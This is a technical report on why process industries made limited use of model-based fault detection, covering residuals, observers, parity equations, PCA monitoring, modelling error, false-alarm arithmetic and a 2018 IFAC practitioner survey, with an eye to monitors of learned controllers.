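# Why industry made little use of model-based fault detection, and what that predicts for monitors of learned controllers

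## How model-based fault detection works and what plants use instead

Model-based fault detection is a control engineering technique for detecting early when a machine or process plant has gone wrong. A computer runs a mathematical model alongside the plant, compares the sensor readings with the model's values, and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. Researchers have worked on the technique since the early 1970s, but process plants such as refineries and chemical works still rely mostly on cruder devices, chiefly alarms that go off when a single reading leaves a fixed range. The main alternative to these alarms is statistical models of past data.

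Plants had reason to want better fault detection. *A review of process fault detection and diagnosis Part I* (Venkatasubramanian, Rengaswamy and colleagues, 2003) cites an estimate that poor handling of abnormal events costs the American petrochemical industry about 20 billion dollars a year. It also describes large plants where operators have to watch as many as 1,500 variables, with new values every few seconds.

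Engineers now train controllers on data, for instance by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward). A monitor can check whether the dynamics model behind such a controller is still accurate by comparing the model's predictions with measurements. If plants had good reasons to avoid model-based fault detection, some of those reasons may also apply to these monitors, though that depends on what the reasons were and whether plants really did avoid the technique.

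### Faults, residuals and thresholds

The International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines a fault as any unpermitted departure of a system property or parameter from its acceptable or usual condition. A failure is a permanent loss of the system's ability to do its job. A leaking pipe, a thermometer that reads two degrees high and a fouled heat exchanger are all faults, and a plant can keep running with any of them. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues follow an older convention in which the fault is the symptom, such as a high reactor temperature, and the broken coolant pump behind it is the root cause.

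Detection means establishing that a fault is present and when it appeared. Engineers then work out which component is faulty and how severe the fault is, and they call the whole process diagnosis.

Detecting a wrong sensor reading requires a second estimate of the correct value. Aircraft and nuclear power plants often get one from duplicate sensors, an approach called hardware redundancy. With three sensors on the same variable, a vote identifies the one that disagrees with the other two. The extra sensors cost money and take up space. Analytical redundancy instead uses a model, which takes the other sensors' readings and the commands sent to the plant and computes what the sensor should read. The difference between the measured and computed values is called the residual.

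With a perfect model and noiseless sensors, the residual of a healthy plant would be exactly zero, and any other value would prove a fault. Real residuals are never zero. Sensors are noisy, and every model departs somewhat from the healthy plant, which is modelling error. The designer therefore needs a threshold. Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, write the usual rule as

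$$J(r) > J_{th} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{fault},$$

where $r$ is the residual, $J$ condenses it into one number (its average size over the last ten minutes, for example) and $J_{th}$ is the threshold. An alarm in a healthy plant is a false alarm. A fault that leaves $J(r)$ under the threshold is a missed detection. Raising the threshold gives fewer of the former and more of the latter, and a filter that reacts quickly to faults also reacts quickly to noise.

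### A tank with a small leak

Suppose a water tank has a cross-section of 10 square metres. Meters on the inlet and outlet both read about 0.5 cubic metres a minute, a sensor measures the level, and a controller holds the level at its setpoint by moving the outlet valve. The tank then starts to leak at 0.02 cubic metres a minute, which is 4% of the throughput and nearly 29 cubic metres a day.

At first the level falls by 2 millimetres a minute. The controller closes the outlet valve a little at a time until the level returns to its setpoint. The outflow is now 0.48 instead of 0.50.

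Suppose the plant relies on a limit check, an alarm that fires when one measured variable leaves a fixed range. A level alarm set 20 centimetres below the setpoint never goes off, because the controller restores the level. An alarm on the outflow would need limits tighter than 4%, and in most plants normal variation in production would set it off all day. Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, calls the limit check simple and reliable, but says it reacts only after a variable has moved a long way, because of either a large sudden fault or a slow one that has kept growing. He wants better methods to detect faults inside closed control loops, such as the one in the tank.

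Now use some physics. Water that enters the tank and does not leave through the outlet must raise the level, so in a healthy tank the quantity

$$r = q_{in} - q_{out} - 10\,\frac{dh}{dt}$$

is zero, where $q_{in}$ and $q_{out}$ are the metered flows and $h$ is the level in metres. Just after the leak starts, the flows are still equal and the level is falling by 0.002 metres a minute, so $r = 0.50 - 0.50 + 0.02 = 0.02$. After the controller has done its work, the level is steady and $r = 0.50 - 0.48 - 0 = 0.02$. The residual equals the leak throughout, whatever the controller does, although a 4% error in one of the flow meters would produce the same number.

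### Observers, parity equations and parameter estimation

A mass balance is enough for one tank. A distillation column or an aircraft has many internal quantities that no sensor measures, and for these the field developed three general ways of getting a sign of a fault out of a model. All three are easiest to follow for a linear system in discrete time:

$$x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + F f(t), \qquad y(t) = C x(t) + s(t).$$

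Here $x$ is the state (the levels, temperatures and so on that determine what happens next), $u$ the known inputs and $y$ the measurements. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ make up the model. Faults in the process or its actuators are $f$, which enters through the matrix $F$, and sensor faults are $s$. Both $f$ and $s$ are zero in a healthy plant.

An observer is a copy of the model that runs next to the plant and uses the measurements to correct its own estimate of the state, $\hat{x}$:

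$$\hat{x}(t+1) = A\hat{x}(t) + B u(t) + K\,[\,y(t) - C\hat{x}(t)\,], \qquad r(t) = y(t) - C\hat{x}(t).$$

The bracket is the residual, and the gain $K$ sets how strongly it corrects the estimate. Subtracting the observer from the plant gives the equation for the estimation error $e = x - \hat{x}$:

$$e(t+1) = (A - KC)\,e(t) + F f(t) - K s(t), \qquad r(t) = C e(t) + s(t).$$

The input $u$ cancels out of the equation, so the controller's actions cannot affect the residual. If the designer chooses $K$ so that all eigenvalues of $A - KC$ have magnitude less than one, the error from a wrong initial state estimate decays to zero, and only a fault can keep the residual from zero. This assumes that the observer uses the plant's true matrices. If it does not, $u$ stays in the equation and the residual changes whenever the plant's operation changes.

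For the tank, with one-minute steps, the observer is $\hat{h}(t+1) = \hat{h}(t) + 0.1\,(q_{in} - q_{out}) + K\,[h(t) - \hat{h}(t)]$. The leak lowers the residual by 0.002 metres each minute and the correction term pulls it back towards zero, so it settles at $-0.002/K$. With $K = 0.2$, the measured level settles 1 centimetre below the estimate, and the gap reaches nine-tenths of that size in about ten minutes. With $K = 0.05$, the final gap is 4 centimetres, which is easier to tell from sensor noise, but reaching nine-tenths of it takes about 45 minutes.

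Much of the literature is about how to choose the gain $K$ and related parameters. The Kalman filter uses the statistics of the noise to choose a $K$ that minimizes the estimation error on average. An unknown-input observer keeps an unmeasured disturbance from affecting the residual, provided the designer knows how the disturbance enters the system. But as Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out, each degree of freedom used to reject disturbances leaves one fewer for telling faults apart. To find out which fault has occurred, designers can run a bank of observers, each insensitive to a different subset of faults, and identify the fault from the pattern of residuals.

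A parity equation gets rid of the unknown state instead of estimating it. Collect the measurements from a short window into one long vector $Y$ and the inputs into another, $U$. In a healthy plant the model then gives $Y = Q\,x_0 + R\,U$, where $x_0$ is the unknown state at the start of the window and the matrices $Q$ and $R$ follow from $A$, $B$ and $C$. Now find a vector $w$ with $w^T Q = 0$. Multiplying by it removes $x_0$ and leaves a residual made only of known quantities:

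$$r = w^T (Y - R\,U).$$

For the tank, two successive level readings are enough. Both contain the starting level with a coefficient of one, so $w = (-1, 1)$ cancels it, and the residual is $h(t+1) - h(t) - 0.1\,(q_{in} - q_{out})$. This is the earlier mass balance divided by the tank's area, with the sign reversed.

It is also what the tank observer computes when $K = 1$. This is an instance of a classical result, cited by Sheikhi and colleagues, that a parity relation is equivalent to a deadbeat observer, one whose starting error falls to zero after a fixed number of steps. Gertler showed in 1991 that once the designer has chosen the residual's properties, the parity and observer methods lead to the same or equivalent residual generators, so the choice between them is largely a matter of convenience.

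Parameter estimation assumes the form of the equations is right, repeatedly fits their coefficients to recent data, usually by least squares, and looks for coefficients that change. Isermann's example is the electric motor that drives the cabin-pressure valve of a passenger aircraft. Voltage $U$, current $I$ and rotor speed $\omega$ obey $U = R I + k_E\,\omega$, where $R$ is the resistance of the windings and $k_E$ is a magnetic constant. If $R$ and $k_E$ are already known, an engineer can compute the parity residual $U - R I - k_E\,\omega$, which shifts when the voltage sensor has an offset. The engineer can also estimate $R$ from the data, and the estimate will rise when the windings deteriorate. Isermann's group combined both methods on the motor and could distinguish ten faults, with about 8 milliseconds of computation on a 16-bit microcontroller.

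The sensor offset in that example is an additive fault, because it adds something to a signal regardless of what the plant is doing. The change in resistance is multiplicative, because its effect scales with the current. Parameter estimation suits multiplicative faults, but it usually works only while the plant's signals are changing. For the tank, one could try to estimate both the area and the leak from the two flows and the rate of level change. While the controller holds the level constant, that rate is zero, so the data contain no information about the area. The estimate of the leak is still correct, at 0.02, because the area matters only when the level changes. For the motor, Isermann recommends using parity equations alone while the input is constant, and injecting a short test signal if one needs to know more.

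### Principal component analysis

The statistical alternative needs no equations for the plant. It grew out of the control charts that factories have long used to track one quality measurement at a time. MacGregor and Kourti (1995) describe how those charts led to Hotelling's $T^2$, a statistic that covers several variables at once, and then to projection methods such as principal component analysis (PCA), which use all the data the process computer records.

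PCA starts from a stretch of data that the engineers believe to be normal. They subtract each variable's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Then they compute the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which are the directions in which the variables tend to move together, and keep the few with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix $P$. The matching eigenvalues go into a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$. For each new standardised sample $z$ the monitor computes two numbers, which *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022) sets out in essentially this form:

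$$T^2 = z^T P \Lambda^{-1} P^T z, \qquad \mathrm{SPE} = z^T (I - P P^T)\, z.$$

$T^2$ is large when the plant moves unusually far in a direction in which it normally varies. SPE, the squared prediction error (many papers call it $Q$), is large when the variables stop moving together in the usual way. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) describes SPE as the indicator for events that break the correlations in the training data.

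The thresholds come from the same normal data. *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) treats the plant as fault-free only while both statistics stay under limits set at the 99% level. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes an automated operator for chemical processes, also uses 99th percentiles and confirms a fault only after three consecutive samples exceed a limit. Its monitor takes in 42 quantities, including controller outputs, so extra controller action is visible even when the controlled variable looks normal.

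In the tank example, suppose that in the past data both flows varied around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and that they moved together so closely that the gap between them had a standard deviation of only 0.005. PCA on the two flows finds one strong direction, in which both rise and fall together, and SPE measures the gap. With the leak, the inflow is 0.50 and the outflow is 0.48. For normally distributed data the 99% limit on $T^2$ is about 6.6, and the leak yields only 0.11, since 0.48 is an ordinary flow. SPE is 0.22 against a limit of about 0.09, so PCA detects the leak, and nobody had to supply the tank's area.

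PCA can also raise false alarms. If the plant raises production and both flows go to 0.60, $T^2$ jumps to about 11. If the operators raise the level by 10 centimetres over ten minutes, the inflow has to exceed the outflow by 0.1 cubic metres a minute, five times the leak, and SPE far exceeds its limit. The mass-balance residual stays at zero in both cases, because it includes the rate of level change and does not depend on the usual production rate. Dynamic PCA, which adds earlier samples of each variable to the data, can learn from successive level readings that a rising level accounts for a gap between the flows, provided the past data contain enough changes of level.

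### From detection filters to a mature field

The model-based methods are older. In a 1971 report for the Man Vehicle Laboratory, Beard described an observer whose gain makes each fault move the residual in its own fixed direction. Jones developed the idea in a 1973 doctoral thesis at MIT, and it became known as the failure detection filter. Around the same time, a group under Rault was trying parameter fitting on jet engines. By 1976 there was enough work for Willsky to survey.

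Early research on model-based fault detection considered chemical plants. Himmelblau's 1978 book, the first on the subject, was about chemical and petrochemical processes, and in the early 1980s he and Watanabe developed observer schemes for a chemical reactor. In 1984, Chow and Willsky gave a general method for constructing parity equations, and Isermann surveyed parameter estimation. Patton, Frank and Clark edited the first multi-author book in 1989.

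The field gained its own institutions in the 1990s. IFAC held its first SAFEPROCESS symposium, on fault detection and safety, in Baden-Baden in 1991, and the steering committee behind it became a permanent technical committee in 1993. Isermann and Ballé published the agreed definitions in 1997. Textbooks followed by Gertler (1998) and by Chen and Patton (1999). Chen and Patton's title includes the word "robust", which suggests that researchers by then saw robustness as the main difficulty.

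Venkatasubramanian and colleagues reviewed three decades of work on model-based fault detection. They found most of it in the aerospace, mechanical and electrical engineering literature, and few applications of observers to fault diagnosis in chemical plants.

### What counts as adoption

Engineers use the word "application" for several different things, so "few applications" is ambiguous. The weakest kind is a published trial, in which somebody runs the method on a simulation, recorded data or a laboratory rig and reports that it worked. Isermann's aircraft valve was a trial, since his group replaced the flap with a lever and a spring for the experiments. So was his diesel engine, which was real but had leaks and blockages that the researchers deliberately built into its air intake. A pilot goes further, because the method runs on a working plant, but only for a limited time, with its developers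 at hand and nobody's safety depending on it. In routine service, the alarm goes to the ordinary operators, who are supposed to act on it, and someone keeps the model up to date after the developers have left.

The number of published papers is therefore a poor measure of how much plants routinely use model-based fault detection. It could understate that use as well as overstate it, since a company that runs such a monitor every day has no particular reason to publish.

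The other difficulty is deciding what counts as "model-based". Venkatasubramanian and colleagues note that process control engineers widely use state estimators, such as Kalman filters, but few use them to diagnose faults. Each of these estimators already computes a residual at every step to correct its estimate. The plant has model-based fault detection once someone sets a threshold on that residual and connects it to an alarm.

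Mass balances are a similar case. A shift supervisor who adds up meter readings to look for missing water is using analytical redundancy as textbooks define it. But checking plant meters against balances developed as a separate research area, called data reconciliation. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues leave it out of their review, though they concede that it is a special case of fault diagnosis. A survey that includes data reconciliation will find far more adoption than one that counts only observers.

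Sheikhi and colleagues class PCA as model-free, and Venkatasubramanian and colleagues group it with the methods based on process history. The latter admit that the border is blurred, since every data-based method extracts some model and many observers use models that engineers fitted to data. For example, if PCA is given the tank's two flows and its rate of level change, the combination left for SPE to monitor is approximately the mass balance, with coefficients learned from the data instead of taken from the tank's dimensions.

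This report calls fault detection model-based if it checks the plant against a quantitative model of its physics or input-output dynamics, even if the model's parameters were estimated from data. This definition includes a Kalman filter or a mass balance with an alarm attached, but excludes PCA and other statistical descriptions of past operation. If PCA counted, the claim that industry made little use of model-based detection would be much harder to defend.

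## What theory says about modelling error and false alarms

If an observer uses the plant's true matrices, its residual depends only on faults. No engineer has the true matrices. Suppose the plant follows

$$x(t+1) = (A+\Delta A)\,x(t) + (B+\Delta B)\,u(t) + F f(t), \qquad y(t) = C x(t),$$

while the observer still uses $A$ and $B$. (A wrong $C$ would add similar terms. The sensors are healthy here, to keep the algebra short.) Subtracting the observer from the plant now gives

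$$e(t+1) = (A-KC)\,e(t) + \Delta A\,x(t) + \Delta B\,u(t) + F f(t), \qquad r(t) = C e(t).$$

The terms $\Delta A\,x$ and $\Delta B\,u$ are new, and they remain even when the plant has no fault. *Design of a robust observer-based fault detection* (2019) derives the same $\Delta A\,x$ term for plants that switch between several linear modes. There, the term appears whenever the observer assumes the wrong mode.

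Once the plant has settled at constant $x$ and $u$, the residual settles too:

$$r = C\,(I - A + KC)^{-1}\,[\,\Delta A\,x + \Delta B\,u + F f\,].$$

The fault and the modelling error appear in the same bracket. If $\Delta A\,x + \Delta B\,u$ equals $F f$ for some plausible fault, the healthy plant produces the same residual as the faulty one, and no choice of $K$ can separate them. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) proves a related result in the other direction, that the effect of a fault on a control loop can be rewritten as an error in the plant model, for the faults it considers. A modelling error is present from the start, while a fault is a later change in the plant, but one residual value is not enough to tell which of them caused it.

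The modelling-error part is also proportional to $x$ and $u$. If both double, it doubles. (With a linearised model, $x$ and $u$ are deviations from the operating point the engineer chose, so the error grows with the distance from that point.)

Much of the classical design theory assumes a more convenient disturbance, a term $E\,d(t)$ added to the plant equation, where the designer knows the matrix $E$ but not the signal $d(t)$. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, following Gertler, define an additive term as an unknown function of time multiplied by a known matrix, and a multiplicative term as a known function of time multiplied by an unknown matrix. An unmeasured trickle of rain into the tank is additive, and a fixed threshold can cover it because the inflow does not depend on how much water the plant is processing. A wrong coefficient is multiplicative. Nearly twenty years after that review,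 *An alternative paradigm of fault diagnosis in dynamic systems* (Ding, Li and Liu, 2022) still listed the efficient detection of multiplicative faults under model uncertainty among the field's open problems.

Multiplicative errors also make the usual statistical test unreliable. That test compares $q = r^T \Sigma^{-1} r$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the residual $r$, with a threshold from the chi-squared distribution, which is correct if the residual is Gaussian. *Anomaly Detection Under Multiplicative Noise Model Uncertainty* (2021) considers plants whose coefficients fluctuate at random, which makes the residual non-Gaussian. The paper therefore derives its threshold from the moments of $q$ over a long recording.

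### The tank with imperfect meters

The mass balance for the leaking tank treated both flow meters as exact. Suppose that each can be wrong by up to 2% of its reading. In a healthy tank with a steady level and a flow of $q$ cubic metres a minute, the worst case is that the inlet meter reads 2% high and the outlet meter 2% low, which gives

$$r = 0.02\,q + 0.02\,q = 0.04\,q.$$

At a flow of 0.5, the residual is 0.02, as large as the leak. The errors can also hide the leak. If the inlet meter reads low and the outlet meter high, the readings for the leaking tank are 0.49 in and 0.4896 out, so the residual is 0.0004.

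At a flow of 1.0, the worst-case error is 0.04, so a threshold that never causes a false alarm must be 0.04. Error in the opposite direction can cancel out up to 0.04 of a leak, so only leaks above 0.08 are sure to raise the alarm. A leak of 0.08 is four times the original leak, or 115 cubic metres a day. Smaller leaks may or may not raise the alarm, depending on the errors in the two meters.

Averaging does not remove a meter's systematic error. If random noise gives the residual a standard deviation of 0.02, the mean of 100 independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.002, which makes the leak easy to detect. But if the meter reads 2% high every time, the mean of those readings is also 2% high.

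Recording the residual while the tank is healthy and subtracting it from then on removes a constant error only if the flow is fixed. If the residual was 0.02 at a flow of 0.5, it is 0.04 at a flow of 1.0, and subtracting 0.02 leaves 0.02. Estimating the ratio of the two meters from data at several flows would remove the error at all of them, as long as the meters do not drift. If they do, someone has to repeat the calibration, and if the tank has already begun to leak, the new calibration makes the leak part of the model.

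Ding and colleagues prove a general version of the tank result. They describe the model's error by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, which bounds how far the true input-output behaviour can lie from the model's. Write $\|(u,y)\|$ for the size of the recorded inputs and outputs taken together. The lowest threshold that rules out false alarms is then

$$J_{th} = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1-\delta^2}}\;\sqrt{\|(u,y)\|^2 - \|r\|^2}.$$

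They emphasise that this threshold falls when a fault makes the residual grow. But squaring both sides of $\|r\| > J_{th}$ and rearranging gives $\|r\| > \delta\,\|(u,y)\|$. The falling threshold widens the margin by which a large fault exceeds it, which helps against noise, but it does not change which faults are detected. The residual must still exceed a fixed fraction of the signals, just as it had to exceed 4% of the flow in the tank.

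### False alarms in a large plant

A threshold that rules out all false alarms is strict, and most designers accept a small probability of one. In a large plant, that probability has to be very small. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues give 1,500 variables for a large plant. If a monitor tests a residual for each variable once a minute, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm per test, it runs 2.16 million tests a day and raises 216 false alarms on average, or about one every seven minutes. If the plant has one real fault a day and the monitor detects it, 216 of every 217 alarms are false. The average is the same if the residuals are correlated, but the false alarms then come in bursts.

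If the residuals contain only Gaussian noise, false alarms are easy to reduce. A false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a threshold of about 3.9 standard deviations, and raising the threshold to 5.0 cuts the 216 false alarms a day to about one. The smallest detectable fault is then about 30% larger, which many plants could accept. Raising an alarm only after three successive exceedances would also remove nearly all of the false alarms.

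Modelling error undoes both remedies. Suppose production changes, and the model's error now shifts the mean of a tenth of the residuals, 150 in all, by two standard deviations. Each mean is then only about three standard deviations below its threshold, so each residual exceeds the threshold by chance 1.9 times a day, and the plant is back to about 290 false alarms a day. If the shift is five standard deviations, each of these residuals is over its threshold about half the time, and waiting for three exceedances in a row does little to prevent false alarms.

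One can also pool all 1,500 residuals into a single statistic by dividing each by its standard deviation and summing the squares. This replaces 1,500 tests a minute with one, so the same false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000 per test gives a false alarm about once a week. But the sum also includes the noise of all the healthy residuals. For independent Gaussian residuals, it averages 1,500 when there is no fault, and the threshold is about 1,712. A fault that affects only one residual has to shift that residual by nearly 15 standard deviations to have an even chance of detection, compared with about 4 when the residual has its own test.

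### Robustness against sensitivity

A designer can base the alarm threshold on the smallest fault that must raise an alarm or on the largest residual that a healthy plant can produce. *Credible Autocoding of Fault Detection Observers* (2013), which assumes a perfect model, uses the residual from the smallest fault as the threshold. With an imperfect model, a healthy plant can also produce a residual. If the largest healthy residual exceeds the residual from the smallest fault, no threshold can both catch that fault and prevent false alarms, so the designer has to change the filter or accept some errors.

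Sheikhi and colleagues write the residual as the sum of a fault term and a mismatch term, and describe amplifying the first and suppressing the second as inherently conflicting aims. How badly these aims conflict depends on whether faults and modelling errors differ in a way that a filter can use. They may enter the plant through different equations or develop at different speeds. A burst pipe changes the residual within seconds, whereas fouling in a heat exchanger makes the model wrong over months, so a filter that responds only to fast changes separates the two well. But the same filter will miss a leak that grows slowly through corrosion.

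Knowing which faults to expect helps, but designing a filter to favour them can make it worse at detecting others. *Distributionally Robust Fault Detection Trade-off Design with Prior Fault Information* (2024) presents filters that are robust to a family of noise distributions and lets the designer favour certain critical faults. Tests on a simulated three-tank system and on a lithium-ion battery cell showed a substantial conflict between detecting those faults and detecting faults that nobody had specified.

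Where to put the threshold also depends on what follows an alarm. In *On Threshold Optimization in Fault Tolerant Systems*, Gustafsson, Åslund and colleagues consider a system that switches to a backup when the detector signals a fault. Such a system fails if the detector misses a fault, or if it raises an alarm and the backup then breaks down. A very sensitive detector can therefore make the whole system less safe if the backup is less reliable than the equipment it replaces.

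### Uninformative data and feedback

The error terms are smaller when the plant is running gently, because they grow with $x$ and $u$, but some faults need large signals to become visible. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) compares the two effects for large systems made up of many controlled subsystems. Its threshold contains a term that grows linearly with the control input, so a larger input helps detection only if the fault's effect grows faster than the threshold.

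The tank has examples of both. The size of the leak depends on the water level, not the throughput, so extra flow only raises the threshold. An outlet meter that reads 10% low produces a residual of $0.1\,q$, against a threshold of $0.04\,q$. Extra flow leaves their ratio unchanged but raises the residual further above any sensor noise.

Some faults have no effect until the plant does something different. Heirung and Mesbah (2019), in *Input design for active fault diagnosis*, give the example of a car driving at constant speed on a straight road, where nothing indicates whether the brakes have failed until the driver taps them. They add that feedback controllers can mask faults for long periods, because they are partly meant to compensate for variations in the plant. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) also states that feedback generally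 weakens a fault's effect and makes detection harder.

This is consistent with the tank example, where the residual equalled the leak whatever the controller did, because that residual included the outlet flow, which the controller changes. Feedback moved the effect of the leak from the level to the outlet flow, so a monitor that uses both loses no information about the leak, provided its model is exact. If the model is not exact, the controller's response changes $u$ and $x$ and therefore the error terms. A good controller also keeps the plant steady, so the data contain little information about coefficients such as the tank's area.

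The controller's design also affects the threshold, and therefore what the monitor can detect. For feedback loops, Ding and colleagues set the threshold at the signal size multiplied by $\gamma b/\sqrt{1-(1+\gamma^2)\,b^2}$, where $b$ bounds the modelling error as the loop transmits it and $\gamma$ depends on the controller. With $b = 0.1$, the threshold is about 10% of the signal size when $\gamma = 1$ and about 32% when $\gamma = 3$. They recommend keeping such controller terms small, which also increases the loop's stability margin.

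The remedy for uninformative data is to inject a test signal, which engineers call active fault diagnosis. *The Design of Auxiliary Signals for Robust Active Failure Detection* notes that watching a process often cannot rule out either the normal model or the failed one, and looks for the smallest test signal that makes it possible to rule one out. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) chooses the test signal and the observer's gain together to speed up the diagnosis. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) limited the test signal's energy in a simulated feedback loop to disturb the plant as little as possible, and identified the correct model after 400 time steps. The computation can be hard because the search for an optimal signal often leads to non-convex optimisation problems. Operators also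 have to accept a deliberate disturbance to production even though there is probably no fault.

### What robust designs recover

When its conditions hold, the unknown-input observer handles modelling error most completely. It estimates $T x$ instead of $x$, with the matrix $T$ chosen so that $T E = 0$. This removes the disturbance $E\,d(t)$ from the residual, however large $d(t)$ is. The method can also work for multiplicative errors. If only a heat transfer coefficient is uncertain, for example, the designer knows which equations contain it, and can choose $E$ so that the error enters those equations as an arbitrary signal.

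The tank has one state and one balance equation, so $E$ is a single number, and $T E = 0$ forces $T = 0$. The observer then removes the whole residual, so the effect of the leak disappears along with the effect of the meter errors. In a plant with more equations and more sensors, part of the residual remains, but a fault that acts only through the doubtful equations becomes invisible. The existence condition that Sheikhi and colleagues give also implies that the observer cannot cancel more independent disturbances than it has independent measurements. If most of the model's coefficients are a little wrong, as seems likely in a refinery, there are too few measurements to cancel all the errors.

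Adaptive thresholds change the alarm limit and leave the residual unchanged. According to *A Novel Fault Detection Approach combining Adaptive Thresholding and Fuzzy Reasoning* (2012), early work used fixed thresholds that did not depend on time or the plant's inputs. That paper credits the adaptive threshold to *Effect of model uncertainty on failure detection* (Emami-Naeini, Akhter and Rock, 1988). The 1988 paper brought knowledge of the modelling error into the design through a "threshold selector", an inequality whose solution gives the set of detectable sensor failures.

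If the tank's flow varies between 0.5 and 1.0, a fixed threshold must be 0.04 to avoid false alarms. At a flow of 0.5, meter errors can hide up to 0.02 of a leak, so this threshold is sure to detect only leaks above 0.06. An adaptive threshold of $0.04\,q$ lowers that limit to 0.04. At a flow of 1.0 the two thresholds are equal, so the adaptive one gives no improvement. It is not sure to detect the leak of 0.02 at any flow in this range.

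At every step, set-based methods compute all the measurements the model could produce given stated bounds on its noise and errors. If a measurement falls outside this set, the model and its bounds cannot both be right. Control theorists call this model invalidation. These methods raise no false alarms as long as the bounds are true. For the tank with a flow of 0.5, the set of possible levels widens by 2 millimetres a minute in each direction, because the meters leave 0.02 cubic metres a minute unaccounted for. After an hour the set extends 12 centimetres either side of the predicted level, and the leak has shifted the actual level by the same amount. Waiting longer does not help, because the set grows as fast as the effect of the leak. Sheikhi and colleagues note that set-based methods cover a broad class of nonlinear systems but need more computing while the plant runs and are difficult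 to scale up.

Another approach is to learn the modelling error from data. Sheikhi and colleagues describe filters that compute the mismatch term from recordings of the healthy plant or of a detailed simulator, then make it as small as possible while keeping a minimum response to faults. For a linear filter, this reduces to a series of quadratic programs that standard software can solve, and the method can come with statistical guarantees for situations not in the recordings. But the recordings have to be representative, and somebody has to know that the plant was healthy when they were made.

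### Whether statistical monitoring escapes

Principal component analysis (PCA) does not require the designer to supply matrices, and it handles constant meter errors better than the uncalibrated mass balance. If the inlet meter always reads 2% high and the outlet meter 2% low, the past data contain that ratio, and the squared prediction error (SPE) measures departures from it. A mass balance with coefficients fitted to the same data would do as well, so the advantage comes from fitting to data rather than from PCA itself.

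But the correlations that PCA learns are also a model, and this model can fail when the operating point moves. For a given valve opening, the flow out of a tank is proportional to the square root of the level. Suppose a PCA monitor learns how valve opening and outflow are related from data in which the level was always near 2 metres. If the operators then raise the level to 3 metres, the same opening passes 22% more water, so SPE rises and the monitor raises an alarm in a healthy plant. An observer with a physical model linearised at 2 metres predicts a 25% increase, so its predicted flow is only 2% too high. At 6 metres its prediction is 15% too high, and the observer has the same problem as PCA. The full square-root equation would give the correct flow at every level.

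Ding and colleagues describe PCA as widely accepted in industry but limited to static processes and dynamic processes in steady operation. Many continuous plants run near a few steady operating points most of the time, so this limit may matter less in practice than in theory. Engineers can also retrain the monitor after each change of operation, but a slow fault present during retraining then counts as normal, just as it did when the engineer calibrated the flow meters.

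### The numbers that theory lacks

Each guarantee against false alarms depends on a bound for the modelling error, which the designer has to find outside the theory. *Linear Optimization of Parameters in Dynamic Threshold Generators* acknowledges that the upper bounds on uncertainty in its threshold are unknown. It replaces them with design parameters and adjusts these until the threshold stays above the residual when there is no fault. The paper applies this method to sensor faults in a jet engine. Tuning the threshold this way may be enough for an engine with plenty of fault-free recordings, but it shows only that the threshold was high enough for those recordings.

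The size of the bound matters more than the choice of method. If the tank's meters are accurate to 0.2% instead of 2%, the alarm-free threshold at a flow of 1.0 falls to 0.004, and any leak above 0.008 is sure to raise the alarm. The same mass balance then detects the leak of 0.02 at both flows, which it could not do reliably with the 2% meters. We cannot work out from theory which of these two cases is closer to a typical refinery, how fast its coefficients drift, or how many weeks an engineer must spend building the model and keeping it accurate.

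## What surveys of practitioners show

Engineers with plant experience might know how large modelling errors are in practice, and they should at least know which fault detection methods their plants use. IFAC, the federation behind the SAFEPROCESS symposia, set up an Industry Committee in 2017 to bring companies and control researchers closer together. In March 2018 the committee asked its members how much practical impact various control technologies had had. Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020) report in *Industry engagement with control research* that 66 of the 77 members answered.

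### The 2018 survey of IFAC's Industry Committee

The questionnaire listed 16 technologies. For each, members chose between high impact in several sectors, high impact in one sector, medium impact, low impact and none. They did this once for the present and once for the future. The list included PID control, the standard feedback controller of industry, as a point of comparison. It also included model-predictive control (MPC), which uses a dynamic model to predict how the plant will respond and chooses the inputs accordingly, and system identification, which means fitting dynamic models to data. These are nine of the 16 results, with the "low or none" figures from a committee newsletter by IFAC (2019):

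| Technology | High impact now | High impact in future | Low or none now | Low or none in future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 78% | 0% | 6% |
| System identification | 65% | 72% | 5% | 5% |
| Estimation and filtering | 64% | 63% | 11% | 3% |
| Model-predictive control | 62% | 85% | 11% | 2% |
| Process data analytics | 51% | 70% | 15% | 8% |
| Fault detection and identification | 48% | 78% | 17% | 8% |
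| Robust control | 26% | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Nonlinear control | 21% | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 44% | 38% | 17% |

Fault detection came sixth with 48%, or about 32 people, and another 35% must have chosen medium impact. The gap to process data analytics is about two respondents, so the order of those two isn't meaningful. The gap to MPC is about nine.

Industry does not appear to have ignored fault detection as a whole. Only one committee member in six rated its impact as low or none. Robust, nonlinear and adaptive control, which Samad and colleagues count among the "crown jewels" of control theory, all did much worse.

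The members also expected fault detection to have more impact in the future. It tied with PID for second place in future impact, behind MPC, and its rise of 30 percentage points was the second largest on the list, after intelligent control's rise from 24% to 59%. Some of this is general optimism, since 14 of the 16 technologies rose. The period the forecast covers is unclear. In their text, Samad and colleagues quote the question as asking about the next ten years, but their table's caption and the newsletter both give five. The period ended in March 2023 if five is right, or runs until March 2028 if ten is.

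### An upper limit for model-based methods

The questionnaire treated fault detection and identification as one item, so a member thinking of observers would have ticked the same box as one thinking of PCA. The survey therefore cannot show that plants passed over model-based methods in particular.

At most about 48% of the respondents believed that model-based fault detection had had a high impact, since anyone who did would presumably have given fault detection as a whole a high rating too. The share could be as low as zero, because all 32 who gave that rating could have had PCA or some other statistical method in mind.

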